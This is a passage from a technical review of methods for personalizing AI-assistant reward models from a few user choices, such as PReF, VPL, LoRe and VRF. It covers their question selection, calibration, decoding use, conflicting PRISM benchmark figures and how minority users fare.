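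The curvature at the peak measures how precisely the answers determine the weight. Each answer contributes p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance, and the penalty contributes 1. The total is 5 × 0.66 × 0.34 + 1 ≈ 2.12, which gives a standard error of 1/√2.12 ≈ 0.69, about as large as the estimate. A rough 95% range for the weight runs from −0.67 to 2.03, so the user might choose the warmer reply anywhere from 34% to 88% of the time. There is about a one-in-six chance that the user prefers colder replies.

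The same calculation with other answers and other penalties gives:

| Times the user chose the warmer reply | Penalty pulls the weight towards | Estimated weight | Predicted chance of choosing the warmer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | (no penalty) | 1.39 | 80% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 16 of 20 | 0 | 1.08 | 75% |
| 5 of 5 | (no penalty) | infinite | 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 1.18 | 76% |
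| 1 of 5 | 1 | −0.22 | 44% |

Twenty answers in the same proportion are enough to determine the sign of the weight, because the standard error falls to 0.46. The regression needs a penalty because, without one, five matching answers would produce an infinite weight and complete certainty.

In the last two rows, the penalty pulls the estimated weight towards 1, the average user's weight. This works like the recommender's average-user remedy and has the same drawback. The prediction for a fairly typical user improves from 66% to 76%, but a user who chose the warmer reply only once in five times gets a prediction of 44%, compared with 34% under a pull towards zero. Pulling towards zero, though, gives a user who has answered nothing a prediction of 50% for every pair, even pairs on which everybody agrees.

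Real users have several weights, so five answers tell us even less about them. With six factors, there is always at least one factor, or mixture of factors, on which the two replies in every pair were the same. The answers give no information about the user's taste in that direction, so the penalty alone determines the estimate there.

### Choosing the next question

PReF uses the curvature to decide what to ask. With several factors, the curvature is a square table of numbers:

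H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + λI.

Each question the user has answered adds one term to H. In that term, the product d dᵀ shows which factors the two replies differed on, and by how much. The multiplier p(1 − p) is largest when the model gave both replies equal probability, and close to zero when it gave one reply a probability of nearly 1. The term λI comes from the penalty. H therefore sums the information about the weights in each direction, and its inverse, H⁻¹, approximates their remaining uncertainty.

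For a candidate pair with factor difference d, dᵀH⁻¹d is the approximate variance of the predicted score gap. PReF picks the pair with the largest variance. Suppose the system has asked only the five questions about warmth, and detail is a second factor. H then has diagonal entries of 2.12 for warmth and 1 for detail, and zeros elsewhere. A pair that differs by one point on warmth has a variance of 1/2.12 ≈ 0.47, and a pair that differs by one point on detail has a variance of 1. PReF would therefore ask about detail for about five questions, until its estimates of the two weights were equally precise.

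This improves on asking about the items that divide people most, because ten divisive films may all measure the same taste. Rashid and colleagues left for later work the problem of choosing items that give independent information. H addresses this problem by giving a low score to any question that repeats an earlier one.

Larger differences always score higher, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume a limit on the length of d. The best direction is then the one in which H⁻¹ is largest (its leading eigenvector), and they have a language model write two replies that differ in that direction. The rule doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. A pair with an uncertain score gap can still be a poor question if the gap is so wide that the user will almost certainly choose the same reply whatever its exact size.

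On simulated users, 15 questions chosen by this rule worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A model trained only on a single simulated user's answers needed over 500. Shenfeld and colleagues also fitted weights for 28 volunteers from 15 chosen questions each. The volunteers then answered 15 random questions, but the researchers used those answers only to test the fitted weights. The saving from choosing questions therefore remains untested on people, whose answers may well be less consistent than those of a language model playing a user with two fixed traits.

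VPL similarly chooses the set of questions whose answers would give the most information about the user, and it does so before the user answers any. In simulated control tasks, such as steering towards a simulated user's preferred place in a maze, Poddar and colleagues got the same performance with half as many questions. They suggest that the method could carry over to language models, but they tested it only in these control tasks.

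### Training a network to read the answers

PReF fits a separate regression for each user. Other designs use data from the training users to learn how to infer a profile from a few answers.

VPL estimates a user's profile with an encoder, a network that takes all the pairs the user has judged and outputs a distribution over possible profiles, with a mean and a variance for each number in the profile. A second network scores replies, given the profile. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalizes distributions that are far from a standard bell curve, so a user whose answers carry little information should get a wide distribution. VPL is more flexible than w·φ because the profile doesn't have to enter the score as a weighted sum.

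The encoder does well with very few answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL, which uses an encoder, with PReF, which uses regression, on simulated users. After five answers, VPL scored 78% and PReF 77%. After 20, VPL scored 80% and PReF 85%. (They describe the scores as win rates in one place and as a measure of predicted choices in another.) The regression evidently makes better use of additional answers, perhaps because only the weights have to be learned.

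The encoder can also fail completely. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on simulated users of four types, who valued helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The encoder gave every user practically the same profile, a failure known as posterior collapse. VPL therefore worked like a pooled model, with 57.0% accuracy compared with the pooled model's 57.1%. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy answers, which make the profile hard to learn, and to the scoring network's ability to predict many choices from the text of the replies alone. Once the network ignores the profile, training can reduce the penalty by making every profile identical.

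One way to test for the collapse is to swap the chosen and rejected reply in every pair of a user's answers, then give the result to the encoder as if it came from a new user with opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder returns the same profile for both. When VPL worked, on a simple dataset about pets, the opposite user's profile was close to the original with all its signs reversed. Kim and Kim's method, SPL, creates an opposite user for each real one during training and pushes the encoder to give the two mirrored profiles. Together with a more flexible distribution, this raised accuracy on the four types to 61.6%.

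The link between sparse data and collapse is less direct than it appears. When Kim and Kim cut each user's answers to between two and four pairs, 31% of the numbers in VPL's profiles varied between users again, but these differences did not raise accuracy above the pooled model's level. SPL's advantage over the pooled model also shrank, from about 4.5 percentage points to 1.2. Collapse is not inevitable, since Poddar and colleagues had reported 61% accuracy for VPL against 53% for a pooled model on their own version of the four-type data. Their users answered questions from a small fixed pool, which is probably easier for an encoder than a new set of texts for every user.

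*One Adapts to Any* uses past users differently, in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. The method keeps w·φ but learns what weights to start from. For each user in training, it moves the weights one small step from the shared start to fit a tenth of that user's pairs, then tests the new weights on the other nine tenths. It then adjusts the starting weights and the factors so that the same step works better for the next user. For a new user, the method takes one such step to fit their answers.

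In the five-answer example, the same answers give quite different weights depending on the starting weight. At a weight of 0, the slope of the log-likelihood is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.15. From a start of 0.5, the slope is 0.89 and the step ends at 0.59. The published step size for PRISM is only 0.001, so unless the factor scores are large, each user's weights barely move from their starting values. Some of the method's gain may therefore come from better shared factors and starting weights, with little fitting to the individual. The gain is also small. The method correctly predicted 64.9% of unseen PRISM users' choices, against 64.2% for a pooled model built on the same embedding.

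VRF, the factor model from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combines an encoder with shared factors. The encoder turns each comparison the user answers into a bell curve over a space of tastes. VRF multiplies these curves together, so narrower curves count for more and each additional answer narrows the result. Each shared factor has its own bell curve in the same space, and the user's weight on a factor depends on how closely the user's combined curve matches the factor's in position and width.

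VRF then lowers its confidence in a prediction when the factors the user cares about disagree over a pair of responses. For example, if a user weights detail and warmth equally and the responses differ by (3, −1) on those factors, the average difference is 1. That would normally give a 73% chance that the user prefers the higher-scoring response, but VRF predicts 65%. VRF would lower the prediction even if it knew the user's weights exactly, so the reduction doesn't quite reflect uncertainty about the user.

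A model is well calibrated if the choices it gives a 70% chance really happen 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between the stated chances and the actual frequencies, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Pooled model | VRF |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per training user | 0.135 | 0.076 |
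| TL;DR, 150 pairs per training user | 0.116 | 0.122 |

VRF is clearly better calibrated than the pooled model on PRISM, where users have given the fewest answers, and slightly worse on TL;DR with the larger amount of data. The VRF paper aims to show that a distribution over tastes is more reliable than a single estimate, but this comparison doesn't test that, because the pooled model has no estimate of the user at all. A fair test would compare VRF's calibration with that of PReF or LoRe.

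VRF is also fast. Once the language model has processed the user's pairs, which every method requires, VRF computes the weights in 0.6 milliseconds and VPL computes its profile in 0.2. PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit weights by repeated gradient steps, take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would take ten minutes and the gradient methods about a day or more. For one person waiting for a reply, a tenth of a second hardly matters, and there are faster ways than gradient steps to solve a regression with six weights. Speed is a reason to choose an encoder only if the system re-estimates weights for very many users very often.

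### Comparisons, thumbs, edits and continued chats

All these methods assume that the user has compared two replies and picked the better one. People using an assistant rarely do that, but the things they do instead could be used as implicit data. Rashid and colleagues called implicit data promising in 2002, and *One Adapts to Any* still lists it as future work for reward models. Each kind of signal needs its own assumptions before it can replace a comparison.

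A comparison between two replies gives the cleanest signal, because the user's strictness affects both equally and cancels out. But the Bradley-Terry model requires a choice, so a user who likes neither reply or can't tell them apart will answer at random unless the system lets them decline to choose. Shenfeld and colleagues let their volunteers choose neither.

A thumbs-up rates one reply on its own, without comparing it to another. The natural model of its probability is σ(w·φ(x, y) − b), where b is how good a reply has to be before this user approves. Some users rate more harshly than others, as in film recommendation, so b must be estimated for each user from the same few clicks as w. Users also choose which replies to rate. If they click only when they are delighted or annoyed, the missing clicks are also informative, but the formula ignores them.

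Edits come closer to a comparison, because they pair the assistant's version with one the user evidently preferred. But not every edit reflects the user's tastes. Someone who changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is correcting a fact, and a model fitted to that edit may record the correction as a preference. Edits that only shorten the text or only make it more formal are much better evidence of taste.

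Continued chatting is the hardest signal to interpret. A user may send another message because the reply was interesting, because it was wrong, or because the task has a second part. A user who leaves may be fed up or may have got what they needed. Unless a developer can tell these cases apart, they can't be sure whether continued chatting should count for or against the reply.

Random errors make a signal less informative. If a signal points the wrong way a fraction ε of the time, then for a pair with even odds it carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about the weights as an error-free comparison. Matching one such comparison takes four signals at an error rate of 25% and 25 signals at 40%. Implicit signals are plentiful, so needing more of them may be acceptable.

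Systematic errors are worse, because more data doesn't remove them. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, a thousand clicks will produce precise but wrong weights, because the model will treat agreement as just another taste. A sensible use of implicit signals is to choose which comparison to ask for next, while estimating the weights from explicit answers only.

### When to ask and when to fall back

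A system that has a few answers from a user can act on its estimate, ask another question or use the pooled model. The best choice depends partly on how uncertain the estimate is and partly on how much harm a mistake would do. In the five-answer example, the sign of the weight is in doubt, but the odds are about five to one that the user likes warmer replies. If the choice is only about tone and a mistake would do little harm, the system should give the warmer reply.

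The pooled model is the better choice when the personal estimate adds more error than information. A user's first few answers are too few to show whether this is happening, since the difference between predicting three and four out of five correctly could easily be chance. The developer has to test on other users, unseen in training, how many answers are needed before personal predictions beat pooled ones. That number depends heavily on the data. For Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, it was about five. For real PRISM users, *One Adapts to Any* reports that weights fitted without the learned start were right 63.1% of the time, below the pooled model's 64.2%, even when all the answers available for fitting were used.

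A gradual fallback needs no threshold. The developer can keep the pooled score and add a personal correction, r(x, y) + w·φ(x, y), with a penalty that pulls w towards zero. A user who has answered nothing gets exactly the pooled model, and each answer moves the score a little way from it. Kim and Kim instead let the network scale the profile's influence up or down. They describe it as moving back towards the common model when the profile is uncertain. With a quarter of the choices reversed, SPL's accuracy hardly changed, at 61.4%, but without this component it fell to 58.1%. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't check whether the network reduced the profile's influence for the users with the most uncertain profiles.

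A question is worth interrupting the user for if the answer could change what the assistant does. After four answers out of five for the warmer reply, one more answer for the colder reply lowers the weight from 0.68 to 0.40, and the system would still pick the warmer reply. It would take four contrary answers in a row to reverse the choice. PReF doesn't choose questions this way, because it is designed to learn the weights as a whole rather than settle a particular choice. For an assistant in use, it is better to ask when two good candidate replies have nearly equal personal scores, the scores are uncertain, and the difference matters to the user. The assistant can then show both replies and let the user choose. It should also sometimes ask users whose weights seem settled, since a user who sees only warm replies has no chance to choose a colder one.

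## Turning a user's score into replies and testing the result

After estimating a user's weights, a developer still has to make the score w·φ influence the assistant's replies. The developer could use reinforcement learning to train a separate language model for each user, but few companies could pay to do this for millions of people. The affordable methods keep one language model, or a few, and apply the user's score while the assistant writes a reply or just afterwards.

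### Picking the best of several replies

Best-of-N requires the fewest changes, because only the scoring of the N replies depends on the user's weights. Take Users A and B from the earlier example, whose weights on detail and warmth are (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and suppose the assistant has written three replies:

| Reply (detail, warmth) | Score for A | Score for B | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
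| Detailed but cool (3, 0) | 6 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Warm but thin (0, 3) | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Some of each (2, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both users would see the third reply if replies were scored with the average of their weights, but with personal weights A sees the first and B sees the second. By each user's own weights, the reply they now see scores one point higher than the third, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that each would choose it over the third 73% of the time.

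The network computes φ once per reply and the rest of the scoring is a short sum, so nearly all the computation goes into generating the N replies. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 8 replies is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 40 is 2.2 above it, so generating five times as many replies raises the gain by only about half. Best-of-N also can't return a warm reply if all N are cool.

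Barreto and colleagues tested the method with 40 replies per prompt, written by two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They used RFM and a pooled model to each select the highest-scoring reply, then compared the two selections using the simulated user's true scoring rule. RFM's selection was better more often, and its lead grew with the number of replies to choose from. Because the scoring rule was independent, this is good evidence that RFM's scores can guide the choice of reply, at least for users whose tastes have the form RFM assumes.

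*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, which introduced VRF, reports a similar test that is harder to interpret. GPT-5 mini wrote eight replies to each PRISM prompt, and GPT-5.1 read the user's profile and compared each method's pick with the pooled model's. VRF did best, but each reply followed a style named after one of VRF's factors, which probably made choosing easier for VRF than for the other methods. The paper also reports win rates relative to the lowest one, so they rank the methods but don't show how often VRF beat the pooled model.

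### Guiding the reply token by token

Reward-guided decoding applies the score while the assistant is still writing. At each step the language model proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the reply so far with each one added. The assistant then picks the token v with the highest value of

log π(v | prompt and reply so far) + λ · (user's score for the reply so far plus v),

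where π is the language model's probability and λ sets how much the user's score counts.

Suppose the language model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.5 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.3, a difference of 0.51 in log-probability. If this user's score is 0.8 higher for the reply that begins "Sorry", then "Sorry" ranks first with λ = 1, because 0.8 exceeds 0.51. With λ = 0.5, the 0.8 advantage shrinks to 0.4 and "Unfortunately" ranks first. Developers have to tune λ for every reward model they train, because even two models trained the same way can produce scores on different scales.

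The assistant writes only one reply, but a 300-token reply with k = 10 candidate tokens at each step requires 3,000 scorings of partial text. A deeper problem is that most reward models learn from complete replies, so they can't reliably score partial ones. For example, a reply may end kindly even if its first six words are blunt.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it guides decoding. They checked whether the decoding formula, summed over all the tokens, ranked the reply a user had chosen above the one the user had rejected. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, a pooled reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly by itself, but the formula that used it ranked only 59% to 60% correctly. The language models ranked 62% to 65% correctly without any reward model, so the guidance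 made the ranking worse. LoRe was a clear exception, ranking 83% of pairs correctly by itself and about 81% as part of the formula with all three sizes of language model.

Across methods, accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would work in decoding. Rezk and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy and by performance in decoding, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. These figures are imprecise because there were only about ten methods to rank, but they don't support the usual assumption that a more accurate reward model will steer better.

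### Mixing models trained on separate factors

A developer can also train one language model for each shared factor and blend them to suit each user. This works because of a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best model for a score r gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

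Let π₁, π₂ and so on be the best models for the separate factors. If the user's weights add up to one, as in LoRe, then the best model for the score w·φ is proportional to

π₁(y | x)^(w₁) · π₂(y | x)^(w₂) · …

The developer trains one model per factor, and a new user requires only new exponents. Suppose there are two possible replies. The detail model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the warmth model gives them 20% and 80%. A user with exponents of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth gets the first reply about 81% of the time.

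The formula is exact for whole replies, but a real system has to apply it one token at a time, which makes the result approximate. With eight factors, the developer also has to train eight models and, unless their parameters can be merged, run all eight for every token.

Bose and colleagues recommend this route for LoRe and show that the specialized models and the user weights could also be learned directly from choices, without a separate reward model. They tested neither idea and measured only how well LoRe predicts choices, partly because they could not ask the people in an old dataset to judge new replies.

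### What in-context personalization costs

In-context personalization needs no shared factors or reward model, only examples of the user's choices or writing in the prompt.

| Method | Extra work for each reply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Writing N replies instead of one | Any language model, including one behind a company's interface |
| Reward-guided decoding | Scoring several possible tokens at every step | Access to the model's token probabilities |
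| Mixing models | Running one model per factor at every step | Training a model for each factor |
| In-context personalization | Reading the user's examples | Room in the prompt |

Eight pairs of 300-token replies add 4,800 tokens to the prompt, but a language model reads a prompt much faster than it writes because it can process all the prompt's tokens at once. Best-of-8 on replies of the same length means writing 2,400 tokens instead of 300. The eight replies can be written in parallel, but the user sees nothing until they are finished, whereas a prompted model can display its reply as it writes. A factor model's advantage is that it stores only a handful of numbers per user, however many answers the user has given, while a prompt grows with each example.

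### Conflicting accuracy figures for PRISM

Any steering method depends on the score being right for the user. The usual check is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reply the user chose gets the higher score. For PRISM users left out of training, the published accuracy figures contradict each other. A dash marks a figure not included here.

| Model | Bose and colleagues | VRF paper | Rezk and colleagues |
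|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.0% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| PReF | – | – | 62.7% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VRF | – | 61.6% | – |

LoRe's ten-point lead over the pooled model appears only in the original paper. In one rerun the two score about the same, and in the other LoRe is eight points behind. Rezk and colleagues also ran a LoRe variant that alternates between updating the factors and the weights, which they say the original code used for its more complex datasets. This variant reached 60.3%, still four points below their pooled model.

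The original 71% is probably wrong. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the PRISM result because of mistakes in preparing the data, and Eldagla and colleagues traced one such mistake to the brackets around rejected replies. Some doubt remains because a pooled model trained on the same flawed pairs scored only 61%, though it should have learned to detect the brackets too.

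The experiments also differ in ways that could move the results by several points:

- **Backbone.** The original LoRe builds on a reward model already trained on many people's preferences. The VRF paper retrains a general language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Rezk and colleagues adapt one with 0.5 billion. Size alone seems to matter little. When the VRF paper increased its backbone to 8 billion parameters, VRF's overall accuracy on PRISM rose by only 0.7 points. But LoRe may depend on starting from a network that already recognizes good replies.
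- **Splits.** Bose and colleagues had 643 training users and about four pairs per new user. The VRF paper had 623 training users and almost ten pairs per new user. Rezk and colleagues had 1,232 training users, which helps a pooled model as well.
- **Tuning.** Bose and colleagues tuned LoRe's rank, while Rezk and colleagues fixed it at 8. They also kept the high learning rate that LoRe uses for its final layer on a frozen network, although they were adapting the rest of the network at the same time. The VRF paper searched over settings for its own method and followed the original tuning procedures for the others.

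The 62.7% shows how PReF does on data it wasn't designed for. PReF relies on many people judging the same pair of replies, and the real PRISM has almost no such overlap. Real conversations also produce this kind of data, so a company would face the same problem. A smaller difference is that Rezk and colleagues rewrote PReF's code, which originally scored pairs of replies, to score single replies so that it could guide decoding. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the new one needed a different way to set the starting values.

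For their main PRISM results, Rezk and colleagues used one pair from each of 139 unseen users, because the decoding formula took a lot of computation to run. The pooled model scored 77.9% on those pairs, compared with 64.5% on the full test set. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the selected pairs may have been unusually easy. The pooled model came first on both sets, but PRISM results based on the smaller set deserve less weight.

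VRF gains 1.4 points over its own pooled baseline, the most of any factor model in the table if the original LoRe figure is excluded. *One Adapts to Any* found a gain of 0.7 points from its learned starting weights. Personal weights have therefore made very little difference to predictions for real PRISM users, who have each given only a few answers.

### Better results with more answers or simpler tastes

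Factor models do better on TL;DR, where each worker judged many pairs. Bose and colleagues report 66.7% for LoRe and 64.3% for the pooled model, using 150 pairs from each training worker and 50 from each unseen one. The VRF paper's rerun found 61.0% for LoRe, 60.4% for the pooled model and 62.4% for VRF. Rezk and colleagues found a much larger gain, from 73.7% to 82.6% for LoRe, and PAL reached 87.0%.

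Those higher numbers probably reflect an easier task. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version of TL;DR as binary and stylistic, which suggests that users fall into two types. They trained on about 2,100 pairs from each of ten users. This setup is close to the best case for a factor model, because a little evidence is enough to identify a new user's type. Even on this task, PReF scored only 65% and VPL 69%, both below the pooled model.

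Personalization doesn't always help with simulated users either. On the most varied version of PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues report 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for the pooled model on unseen users. In the VRF paper's rerun, the pooled model scores 90.5% and LoRe 88.6%. PReF reaches 94.4% for users it trained on but only 81.1% for new ones, evidently because its factors fit the training users too closely. VRF reaches 95.1%.

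RFM's results come from its own developers. On the simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes, accuracy rose as each new user gave more answers:

| Answers from the new user | RFM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

With five answers or fewer, RFM was only a little better than guessing, because many combinations of 13 tastes are consistent with so few answers. When Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of users, RFM matched or beat the pooled model in most cases after 50 answers. Those reward models probably agree with one another more than individuals do, so the researchers expect a larger advantage with real users. The PRISM results so far don't support this, although no one has run RFM itself on PRISM in these comparisons.

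### Accurate scores and better writing

Accuracy on old pairs matters only if it leads to better new replies. To test this, Rezk and colleagues needed examples of each user's ideal reply, so they built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The chosen reply in each pair is the author's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. They trained on data from 485 authors, then generated titles for 126 others and measured how many words these shared with the real titles, using ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100.

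| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Decoding with the pooled model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Decoding with LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Decoding with PReF | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

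The pooled model ranked 85% of title pairs correctly, LoRe 66% and PReF 51%, yet the titles they produced were almost equally good. Across methods, Kendall's τ between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size. With the two smaller language models, putting examples in the prompt worked less well than the pooled model, apparently because those language models couldn't make good use of the examples. From 3 billion parameters up, retrieving the author's most relevant past examples worked best. With 7 billion parameters, it beat the best reward model by about three points, and using more than the main test's eight examples improved it further.

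Rezk and colleagues then used each reward model to compare the titles it had helped generate with titles generated without it. The pooled model scored its own titles higher 99.9% of the time. The alternating version of LoRe did so 96% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter language model, although its titles averaged a ROUGE-1 of 41.1, well below the 45.5 achieved without personalization. The rates were 74% for standard LoRe, about 55% for PReF and about 50% for VPL, so the inflated scores came mainly from the pooled models and one version of LoRe.

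The grades are near-perfect because the reward model that guides decoding also grades the replies. Like Meta's training of its chat model, decoding can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the same mistakes then raise the grade. This win rate shows that the search worked, but it can't show that a user would be pleased.

This test is valuable because it compares new text with something the user really wrote. But paper titles are unusual in leaving little room for taste, because they depend mostly on what the paper is about. The pooled model's 85% also suggests that much of the ranking task is recognizing which title fits the abstract. Using one real title as the standard is also narrow, since an author might have been equally happy with a title that shares few of its words.

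Several choices in the design favour prompting. The examples in the prompt contain titles the author wrote, which the language model can imitate directly, while a chat user normally provides only choices between machine-written replies. Rezk and colleagues also tested only reward-guided decoding, so best-of-N might have done better. The pooled model, LoRe and one simpler method produced nearly identical ROUGE scores at every size, possibly because the chosen values of λ were too low for the user's score to have much effect. The result is good evidence that accuracy can't replace a test of the writing, but weaker evidence that prompting will beat factor models in ordinary conversation.

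### When prompting fails

Barreto and colleagues got the opposite result. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices made by a simulated user and asked which of two new replies that user would prefer. Neither model did better than chance. RFM, given ten answers per user, was right about 70% of the time.

This experiment favours factor models as strongly as the titles favour prompting. The simulated users' preferences depended on properties such as the proportion of vowels in a reply, how often neighbouring words alliterate, and how many words are antonyms of words in the prompt. Such preferences have no human reason behind them for a language model to infer from ten choices. RFM had already learned its factors from 60 other simulated users with tastes built from the same 13 properties, so those factors reflected the kinds of difference to expect. The prompted models were given only the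 one user's choices. They also date from 2024, so their failure is weak evidence about current models.

The results of both experiments depend on how the user's taste shows itself. If users have written text of their own, or a few examples make their tastes obvious, a capable language model can pick those tastes up from the prompt. If a taste is hard to put into words but many other people share it, a factor model can use what it learned from them. No one knows which case is more common among chat users. A fair comparison would give both methods the same answers from the same real people.

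Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated people. PRISM's participants had each written instructions for how an assistant should behave. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized replies 61.9% of the time, while PReF's replies won 76.7% of the time after it learned from five answers and 80.2% after ten. But language models playing the participants gave these answers, and a language model also judged the replies. PReF may therefore have learned what such models predict the participants would like, which would give it an advantage over instructions the participants wrote themselves. The prompt also contained no examples of choices, although prompting with such examples worked best in the test with titles.

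### PReF's test with real people

The best direct evidence that a factor model can please people comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' study of 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer's first 15 choices set their weights, and the next 15 tested those weights. In the test, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's standard answer and a personalized revision of it, without knowing that the purpose of their choices had changed.

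To produce the personalized reply, the researchers had GPT-4o revise its answer in a variety of styles and used the volunteer's weights to pick one revision. They used this method, called best-of-N, because they couldn't retrain GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalized reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The researchers counted a tie when a volunteer had no preference.

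The result is encouraging, especially since the factors came from simulated users with seven simple contrasts in style. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent, because the volunteers differed so much. Some preferred the personalized reply almost every time, and others were close to indifferent, perhaps because none of the seven contrasts mattered to them. Shenfeld and colleagues plot results for only 25 participants and don't explain why the other three are missing.

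The study can't show how much of the 67% came from personalization, because it compared revised, personalized replies with unrevised standard ones. If most people prefer an answer that GPT-4o has revised to be more engaging or more concise, PReF could win without using any information about the individual. Two extra comparisons would separate these explanations, one using a revision picked by a pooled model and the other using a revision picked with another volunteer's weights. If another volunteer's weights worked just as well, the gain would not come from tailoring the reply to the user.

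### A fairer test

A company that wanted to know whether a factor model would help its users could run a test along these lines:

1. **Recruit real users whose choices played no part in training.** They should bring their own prompts, and the developer should fix the rank, the penalty and λ beforehand using other people's data.
2. **Collect the same answers for every method.** Each user might judge 15 pairs, which the factor model uses to fit the weights and the in-context method places in the prompt.
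3. **Produce new replies in four ways.** One uses the factor model, one a well-tuned pooled model, one the user's examples in the prompt, and one the factor model with a stranger's weights. All of them should start from the same language model and have a similar computing budget, so that best-of-8 doesn't compete with a single attempt.
4. **Let the user judge, without knowing which method wrote which reply.** If that is too expensive for every comparison, a language model can judge the rest, provided that it had no part in training or generation and that the developer has checked its verdicts against these users' own.
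5. **Report results for each user.** The report should include how many people did worse than with the pooled model, since an average can hide them.

Such a test needs more users than PReF's study had. That study's confidence interval implies that individual win rates had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. With that much variation and 15 test comparisons per user, a study would need about 200 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. To detect a true win rate of 52%, which is closer to the gains on PRISM, it would need more than 1,200.

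## Users whom the shared factors describe badly

Suppose a factor model predicts 90 users' choices with 90% accuracy and does no better than chance (50%) for 10 others. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, which looks respectable even though one user in ten gets useless scores. This can happen before the assistant has any users. The model may have too few factors, the penalty may pull unusual users towards the average, or the training data may contain nobody who shares their taste.

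### Why rare factors go first

A rank that is too low would produce these figures. In a simple example, 100 users judge the same pairs of replies, each following their own taste 90% of the time. Ninety of them care only about detail and ten only about warmth, and the two qualities vary independently across the pairs. PReF starts from a singular value decomposition, in which the strength of each pattern is proportional to the number of users who follow it. Leaving random errors aside, detail explains 90% of the variation in the table and warmth 10%, so a model with one factor keeps detail. The best weight it can give the warmth users is zero, because knowing which reply is more detailed doesn't help predict their choices.

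Developers who choose the rank by average accuracy would probably notice this case, since a second factor would lift the average from 86% to 90%. But if only one user in 100 cared about warmth, the gain would be 0.4 points. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, accuracy varied by about one point between random splits, which would hide a gain that small.

The shared factors describe minority users badly when those users care about something the majority ignores, not merely because they are outnumbered. If the ten users simply disliked detail, a negative weight on the detail factor would predict their preferences as well as anyone else's (LoRe, which forbids negative weights, would need another factor).

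*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a similar effect in recommenders that fill in missing ratings by finding the lowest-rank table that fits the known ones. When a small group's favourite items have few ratings from other people, predicting zero for those items can keep the rank lowest. The system then suppresses those items and serves the group badly. The formal result assumes that the system doesn't show people items outside their predicted tastes.

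### A penalty that suits typical users

In the earlier five-answer example, pulling the estimate towards the average user's weight of 1 misjudged someone who preferred colder replies. More answers correct this error only slowly. Take the same penalty (λ = 1), a typical user whose weight on warmth is 1 and an unusual one whose weight is −1, and suppose that their answers match their tastes exactly. For two replies one point apart in warmth, the model predicts that each user will pick the warmer one this often:

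| Answers so far | Typical user (true figure 73%) | Unusual user (true figure 27%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 73% | 51% |
| 10 | 73% | 41% |
| 20 | 73% | 35% |
| 50 | 73% | 31% |

Each PRISM user in Bose and colleagues' experiment supplied about four answers, and with that many the model still leans slightly the wrong way. The penalty is still sensible for the population as a whole, because if users' weights follow a bell curve around the average, a penalty of the right strength minimizes the average error. It does this by allowing larger errors for people far from the average, especially those who answer few questions.

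### People missing from the training data

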